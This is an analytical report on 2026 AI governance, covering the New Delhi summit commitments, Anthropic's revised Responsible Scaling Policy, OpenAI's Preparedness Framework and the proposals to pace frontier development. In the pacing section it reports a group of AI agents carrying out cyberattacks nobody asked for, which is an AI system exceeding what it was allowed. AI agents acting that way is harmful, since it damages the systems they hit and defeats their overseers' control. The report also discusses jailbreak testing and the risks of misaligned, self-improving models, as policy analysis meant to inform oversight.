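| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI, and a playbook | "Recognize" that the principles would guide them; "take note" of the playbook |

These verbs create very little obligation. At the United Nations, "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi text is not a UN document, but diplomats who draft such texts know the usage. "Voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages, and "safety" and "risk" do not appear.

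The declaration's endorsers only took note of the charter as a voluntary framework, so The Asia Group overstates the commitment when it describes the charter as "committing nations to expand affordable access". By Singh and colleagues' count, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, far fewer than endorsed the declaration.

One of the seven working groups that prepared for the summit was called Safe and Trusted AI. It proposed an "AI Safety Commons" where countries in the Global South could find shared resources for testing AI systems. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose, so the idea seems to have survived without the word "safety". Shared tests could be useful to countries that cannot afford to develop their own. However, the declaration does not require companies to run those tests or governments to act on the results.

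The principles on energy show that a voluntary text may change little when large investments conflict with it. India signed them at a summit where Indian companies announced enormous data centres. An essay by Adarsh Ranjan in Singh and colleagues' collection cites an estimate that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Ranjan objects that India has no binding sustainability requirements for data centres and argues that the government should write them into policy before construction goes ahead.

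### The final list of endorsers

The Indian ministry's final list has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus those two organisations, apparently counting the organisations twice.

Earlier reports have lower figures because governments kept joining. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

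The list includes the United States, China, Russia and Britain, as well as pairs of governments that agree on very little, such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. The Government of India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) hailed a "strong global endorsement" of the country's vision of responsible AI. Bringing those governments together was a diplomatic success for India, but they could all endorse the text partly because it took no position on the matters that divide them.

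Several large developing countries did not sign, including Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan and Argentina. Neither did the African Union Commission, which had signed in Paris. Because the text is so mild, they probably had other priorities or never got round to signing, rather than objecting to it.

### Two promises from 13 companies

Vaishnaw announced the companies' text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduces "two significant commitments" but counts four, because he lists the testing of AI systems across languages and settings three times.

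The two commitments are:

1. Companies will analyse how people really use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. The aim is to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
2. Companies will strengthen their evaluations of AI systems in different languages, cultures and practical settings, especially in the Global South.

The Asia Group names 11 of the 13 companies: seven global developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian companies (BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the same four Indian companies. All seven global developers had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, both of which were more demanding.

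Fortune's heading for the New Delhi text, "A pair of safety commitments", overstates how much the promises concern safety. The second promise does relate to safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might not refuse it in another language. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as extending safety testing to more languages. But a company could keep the promise by testing whether its model answers accurately in those languages, without testing whether anyone can misuse it.

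| Question | Usage data | Testing in more languages |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Partly. Companies must publish findings but can choose which | Barely. No list of languages and no standard to meet |
| Dated? | Yes. By the next summit, in June 2027 | No |
| Checkable? | Anyone can see whether a report exists, but only the company has the data behind it | Only if the company publishes its tests |
| Costly? | Little for companies that already publish such data | Some work, though it also helps them sell their products |
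| After a breach? | No penalty | No penalty |

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles that the G7 introduced in 2023. Reports in a common format would make the companies easier to compare, though they would still be the companies' own accounts.

### What usage data can show

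The first promise is the better of the two because it has a date and a visible result. Labour ministries can survey employers about AI, but they lack the companies' data on which tasks millions of people give their models. According to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026), companies may share their statistics directly or through international collaborations.

The promise leaves companies to decide what to measure, and their choice can greatly change the result. Suppose one user sends a model 90 messages about programming and nine others each send it one message about homework. Programming accounts for 91 percent of the messages but only 10 percent of the users. Both figures are correct, and a company could publish either. If two companies choose differently, nobody can combine their figures to describe the whole market.

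Usage data alone also cannot show what is happening to jobs. If Indian programmers use a model heavily, they may be getting more done, or their employers may be preparing to hire fewer of them. Researchers would need to link the data to wages and hiring, and the companies have not promised data detailed enough to do this.

The New Delhi pledge probably changed nothing for some signers. Anthropic had started publishing an index of how people use its Claude models on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Both could have kept the pledge by carrying on as before. The pledge might have more effect on a company that had published nothing comparable, so that company's 2027 report will be a better test of whether the pledge works.

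### Testing in more languages

The second promise addresses a real weakness. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) explain that language models work better in some of the world's roughly 7,000 languages than in others, and that testing is uneven too. They cite a Microsoft Research review that found some languages with millions of speakers in only one benchmark, or standard test. They call the promise "a massive step forward" but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise.

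The easiest way to nominally meet the pledge is to translate an existing test. A company could, for example, translate an English test of medical knowledge into Hindi and report a high score. But a test written for Western patients may contain little about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India, or about the stigma that affects how people ask about an illness. The score would then not show whether the model helps Hindi speakers in India.

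Bhatia and colleagues prefer tests that local experts help design. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, built one called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who knew which terms people use and how long they want answers to be. Such tests cost more than translations, and the New Delhi text does not require them. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* describes the initiative as preserving companies' flexibility over tools and methods.

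The promise also covers only testing, so a company that finds its model gives bad medical advice in a particular language can record the result and leave the model as it is. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results periodically and tell the communities they consulted what has improved. They also want outside researchers to be able to test models without facing legal threats or having to be chosen by the company.

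The pledge is likely to have the least effect on companies that already test as part of their business. Sarvam sells models for 22 Indian languages, so it has to test them in those languages regardless of the pledge. Global companies that want Indian customers have a similar incentive, though a weaker one for languages whose speakers have little money to spend. An effective pledge would have named some of those languages.

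### Follow-through since February

No company is late yet, because the usage reports are not due until June 2027 and the promise on languages has no deadline.

The Asia Group reports that, at the time of the summit, Anthropic was already developing locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, whose software transcribes court hearings. Cohere's research arm released models covering more than 70 languages. These projects fit the second promise, but the companies announced them at about the same time as the promise, so they must have planned them beforehand. The projects count towards compliance but are little evidence that the promise changed what the companies did.

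Computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune that it was a good sign there were any commitments at all, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that child safety, national security and loss of control over AI had all come up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none appeared in the official outcome. Russell's hope depends on later commitments being stronger, but companies promised less in New Delhi than they had in Seoul.

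### The hands on the stage

The announcement became famous for a photograph. After Vaishnaw had called the executives to the stage, Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined them and took the hands of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on his left and Google's Sundar Pichai on his right. *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how he then beckoned all 13 executives to raise their joined hands in a chain. Everyone held hands except Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other. They avoided each other's hands for several seconds, then each raised a fist.

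The scene spread quickly on social media as a symbol of the rivalry between their companies. "I didn't know what was happening," Altman told the Indian outlet Moneycontrol. He said he was confused when Modi grabbed his hand and was not sure what the executives were supposed to do. Anthropic declined to comment.

Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, promising a clearer focus on safety. His latest quarrel with Altman was about advertising. OpenAI was starting to put adverts in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, while Anthropic made its money mainly by selling Claude to businesses. Earlier in February, Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials ridiculing OpenAI's plan, and Altman had called them dishonest.

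OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the New Delhi commitments that day, and each agreed to the same usage report and the same language tests. The commitments required very little of anyone, and they would have been the same if the two chief executives had held hands in the photograph.

The gesture could also matter if companies will be careful only when they trust their rivals to be careful too. In that case, visible hostility between two chief executives is a bad sign and might make them slower to attempt a harder agreement. But a few awkward seconds are weak evidence of how far two companies will cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's released models in 2025, which took more trust than holding hands because each let a competitor look for faults. Altman's explanation is also plausible, since Modi's gesture seems to have caught him by surprise.

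### Breadth and depth

Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's declaration refers to AI safety. The table shows their counts alongside the number of endorsers, which for New Delhi comes from the official list.

| Summit | Endorsers | References to AI safety | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | China, India, Russia |
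| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | None of the leading AI powers |

This only loosely fits the trade-off that theorists of cooperation describe, in which a group gains members by lowering its terms. The Asia Group similarly credits the non-binding approach with lowering the barriers to joining. But Seoul's declaration was no more demanding than Bletchley's, and it had fewer endorsers because a smaller group of leaders met there.

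Counting mentions of safety is also a poor measure of a declaration's depth, since a government can affirm the importance of safety 15 times without doing anything new. All four declarations were shallow, judged by what they made governments do differently. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the declarations' topics changed more than governments' obligations shrank, because governments had hardly any obligations to begin with.

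The Paris and New Delhi statements differ more in how much they left open to dispute than in depth. The Paris signatories took positions that a government could reject, such as their warning about market concentration and their call for a global dialogue on governance. The United States and Britain rejected the statement, which showed something about what each of them wanted. The New Delhi endorsers mostly took note of voluntary projects, so governments had little to reject. The 90 New Delhi signatures are therefore weaker evidence of governments' views on AI than the two refusals in Paris.

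Singh and colleagues see more value in the breadth. They argue that India proved a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation, and that the new priorities will be hard to reverse. Their employer, Carnegie India, helped the working group behind the Global AI Impact Commons, so they are not neutral judges of the summit. They may still be right about the politics. A forum that includes China, Russia and the United States could be useful if its members ever want to agree on something harder, and keeping it going is easier than starting one in a crisis.

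### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Singh and colleagues' collection suggests two tasks for the hosts. Switzerland could try to turn "security" and "trustworthiness" into norms precise enough for governments and companies to follow. It could also open talks on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would independently audit AI models for countries and start-ups that cannot afford their own audits. Such an institution would give outsiders a way to check companies' claims, which none of the company pledges has done. But it would need the companies' cooperation, and the American government's rejection of global oversight makes an institution with any authority unlikely.

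The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, sets out a more modest plan in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. It launched a report in New Delhi on strengthening AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether systems do what their makers claim, and intends to put the findings into practice with its partners before the Geneva summit.

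The companies' usage data is also due by the Geneva summit. Anyone can count the reports on 21 June 2027, as METR counted safety frameworks after Paris. It will take longer to learn whether the reports are useful to a labour ministry, and the companies have not agreed on who should judge that.

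## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi Declaration appeared, Anthropic withdrew a promise it had made in September 2023 to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. That promise could have restricted the company far more than anything in the declaration. It was part of Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company could change it without anyone else's consent. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report.

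### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because they were for models several generations away. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause.

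Anthropic planned to test its models often enough to detect when they were approaching a threshold. It measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency. It would test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold. If a test gave no warning, effective compute could therefore increase fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

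In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits to several small breaches of these rules in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal. In October 2024 it began to loosen the rules it had failed to meet, extending the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin. It had decent reasons, since the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably.

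The promise to pause also had an exception. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

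The old policy did change what Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something very like it, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. That work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. This is an insider's judgement, but direct testimony about a pledge's effect is rare, and Karnofsky's is more believable because he doubts whether the result was worth all the effort.

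### The next level

ASL-3 had been manageable, but the levels above it would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from governments' hackers. The research organisation RAND calls its highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable of these attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

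Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgement of risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were less capable, or safeguards better, than they were. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

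Anthropic was already close to one of the lower thresholds. On 10 February 2026 it said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level, but would not by itself have required a pause. Anthropic removed the threshold in the new version two weeks later.

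### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless a rival is about to pass the same threshold unprotected | No general promise; delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
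| Existing safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| Security against governments' hackers | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | Only the higher one |
| Future safety work | Safeguards required by the next level | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
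| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some internal models |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert input | Public external review in limited circumstances |

Anthropic withdrew its promise to add stronger safeguards later and to pause if they were late, but it did not lower any safeguard it already had.

The roadmap sets goals that Anthropic believes it can reach, and the company grades its own progress. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it did this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it was met. Another goal was to "launch" ambitious security research projects, which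 Anthropic could do without improving its security.

A Risk Report is more demanding than a roadmap in some ways, although no level of risk automatically stops a release. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and admit when a model is dangerous even if rivals' models are no safer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead.

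An outside organisation must review the report only if Anthropic has concluded that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, and has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees almost everything and publishes its opinion. Karnofsky defends the late trigger by saying that nobody had much experience of such reviews and that suitable reviewers without ties to Anthropic were hard to find. He concedes that the trigger should ideally come somewhat earlier.

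### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 contains what remains of the promise to pause. It covers three situations:

1. Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
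2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
3. A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

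These commitments are conditional and don't cover the most dangerous case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In the two-company game, promising to be careful only if the rival is careful would be a sensible strategy for a stag hunt. But Anthropic is committed to a delay only if it knows what its rivals are doing, and it says in the appendix that "in many cases" it will not have enough information.

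The new policy therefore reverses the burden of proof. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and cannot tell how well a close rival protects its own. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet its own standard or pause, unless it could show that the rival was about to pass the threshold unprotected. Under the new policy, it may continue unless it has strong evidence that the rival is careful. If every frontier developer copied the appendix and kept its safety work secret, none would ever have to delay.

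Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small. He prefers to leave a company free to act because it can rarely be sure of its rivals' safeguards, and because a badly drafted promise might force it into a pause that nobody thinks is useful.

### Changes since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current one on 2 December.

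| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Says that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the threshold for AI research; limits who sees full Risk Reports |

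The April wording reintroduced the possibility of a pause without requiring one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover, but nobody could prove that the company had failed to consider it.

Giving the Trust a say over reviewers was an improvement, because managers no longer decide alone who checks their work. But the July version weakened a different check. In February, Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, partly so that they could object if the public version was misleading. It now promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

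Anthropic took three attempts to define the threshold for AI research. Under version 3.4, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

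Anthropic counts the threshold as met only if overall progress speeds up. Suppose other obstacles would have cut the annual gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have tripled the gain, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, reasoning that such a trend could continue without accelerating. The drawback is that the company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers before the rule applied.

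### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case for dropping the promise has five steps:

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do, not on any one of them.
2. If one company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The company that stopped loses its ability to do leading safety research and to influence policy.
4. Its sacrifice is unlikely to persuade the others to stop, because tests rarely prove that a model is dangerous and governments have shown little appetite for strict rules.
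5. A company should therefore promise alone only what it can achieve alone, and leave the rest to rules that bind everyone.

The first step is true but proves little, because a careful company's models also add to the danger. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 5.9 percent. If one pauses and the other two do not change, the total falls to 4 percent. But if the pause leads the other two to take more chances, and each one's risk rises to 3 percent, the total returns to 5.9 percent.

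These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how rivals respond. In its second step, Anthropic assumes that rivals respond badly, or at least no better than before. Anthropic accepts that the situation "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky is more definite, writing that some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also denies that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. If he means that those companies would rather race than have everyone be careful, then no voluntary agreement would satisfy them, and only a law could stop them from racing.

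The third step is weaker for a short pause than for a long one, and the old policy could have required either. A company that stops training for two months keeps its researchers and existing models, so it can continue most of its safety work, but if it stops for three years it may run out of customers and investors.

Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports the fourth step. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the danger was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused during such a long period of doubt would look deluded and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit.

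### Was it ever a commitment?

The most damaging objection is that a promise is worth something only if a company keeps it when doing so is hard. Anthropic's promise to pause gave it a reputation for caution for more than two years, but the company dropped the promise when its leaders foresaw that keeping it would hurt the company.

Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision and always had an exception in case rivals were careless. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, when METR suggested that a company might continue despite unacceptable danger if others were racing ahead. METR wanted such a company to tell its staff, board and government openly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky also says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so it was not a last-minute move to get a particular model released.

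He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They quote Anthropic's description of the policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. Someone who relied on that description had no particular reason to look for an exception in a footnote.

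The pause was a voluntary commitment with an exception, and Anthropic followed its published procedure for changing it, so withdrawing it was not a breach. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was tested, so it is unknown whether the company would have kept it. Anthropic kept the part of the policy that was easier to carry out, as Downs and colleagues would expect when nobody enforces a demanding promise.

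Another objection is that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now point to Anthropic when weakening their own. Several did so by that summer. Anthropic may have made this easier, but it did not start the trend. Some of these companies had already written exceptions for rivals' behaviour in 2025, and Semafor notes that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

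Karnofsky expects little harm from this because he does not believe any frontier developer would have paused for long. He thinks companies that admit this give regulators a more accurate picture. Regulators might conclude that the industry's safety recommendations are empty talk, or that they cannot leave safety to companies, and he thinks both conclusions are mostly correct.

Williams and Freund first viewed the new policy negatively but became more positive about it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the third option because the second would tempt the company to understate the danger of its own models. They also valued the Risk Reports, which explained decisions about internal models that other companies did not discuss in a structured way.

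They still list several faults. Dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and admitting the danger in a report will attract less attention than a pause would have. Anthropic still mostly assesses its own performance. It could have promised a minimum budget for safety or required the board's approval for the most capable models, neither of which depends on what rivals do. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it. Amodei has since called for legislation to slow frontier development.

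### The threshold arrives

The company soon had a chance to show how it would behave without the promise. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

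METR worked from a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings. Anthropic had not yet declared the research threshold met, so its policy did not automatically require the review. The review was a better check than anything the old policy had produced, and in it METR disagreed with the company on an important point.

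Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though the company was uncertain about this.

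Under the old policy, crossing the equivalent threshold would have required safeguards that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not put in place in time, so the company would have had to pause or slow down. Under the new one, Anthropic could declare that the threshold had been met and continue. This fits his prediction that the company would assess itself more honestly once a bad result had less serious consequences. Another explanation is that Anthropic was about to sell shares, and the law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts.

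On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted the company to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". He still called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

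The delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to. It also weakens the claim that any pause by one company is self-defeating, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. But the delay lasted only six weeks, while the argument is about years, and Anthropic chose the length itself. It is not clear that any rule in its policy would have stopped it from going ahead.

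### Two promises by OpenAI

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by keeping its promise but widening the exception. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

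OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's old exception than to its new appendix, because OpenAI has to justify lowering a high standard. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and raises it only in certain conditions. OpenAI must also announce the change, so outsiders would know it had used the clause if it followed that requirement.

The last condition is weaker than it looks because it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a similar model at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

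OpenAI's other promise was simpler and did not depend on rivals. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Computing power is what a frontier developer most needs for its products, so OpenAI appeared to be giving up something valuable.

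Less than a year later, in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

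The promise included a number but was still hard to check because, according to Fortune, it was unclear whether OpenAI would supply the computing power evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. The amount was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it owed the team 20, or five a year if spread evenly. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2 percent of it.

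OpenAI had made the promise to support one effort, and then closed the team responsible for it. The company could still argue that it had until July 2027 to provide the rest of the computing power, and that safety research by other teams should count. The public learned of the shortfall from people who had seen the team's requests turned down, because OpenAI had not published how much computing power the team received.

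## September to December 2026: rival companies agree to slow down but not how

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own, it argued that only rules for the whole industry could work. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to get such rules, and within days the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development should slow down. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed limits, but they disagreed about what to limit and how to measure it. In the meantime, both had released their most capable models.

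### Why the question came up then

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for starting now. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

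An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a dire warning about AI, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and OpenAI had published its own call for mandatory safety rules a few days before the essay.

Amodei thought that proposals for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to have the faults that researchers most needed to study. The models of 2026 had many of these faults. He thought an extra year or two of research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. The case for pacing therefore depends on how companies use the time. If a developer postponed a training run and used the delay to invent a better training method, it would end up with a more capable model without understanding it any better.

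### Amodei's three steps

Amodei asked for three things, which companies and governments could do in any order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
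3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two needed the consent of others. Amodei said pacing meant that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and that the evaluators would confirm they had. He was explicit that it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

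He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR, his example of a suitable evaluator, can only report what it finds. In the two-company game, evaluators raise the chance of catching a company that rushes, but the proposal adds no penalty beyond any that customers, staff or governments might impose.

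For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China and other rivals by difficulty. ABC News reports that he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent. But no one can measure how fast a foreign laboratory's AI is improving its successor as easily as inspectors can count missiles.

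### What the others endorsed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would admit them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. Amodei was less confident, because he thought some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support to be legal.

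Altman also said that progress would still be rapid, but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (post quoted in ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). He thought safety measures such as monitoring were worth the delay they cause. Outsiders can't hold OpenAI to that standard, because they can't observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.

OpenAI's earlier statement was stronger in one respect. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would argue for international ways to decide when development should "slow or stop", even if its own models advanced more slowly as a result. He also wanted federal rules on independent assessment and incident reporting, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Altman made a similar case to the UN Security Council that month. These were promises to argue for rules, so OpenAI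 could keep them without slowing down.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also said that AI development needed to slow, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, counted him among the essay's supporters. But ABC News named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to embedded evaluators. Earlier in the year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested, as Amodei had, that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Someone who holds that view can support a joint limit without slowing down before one exists.

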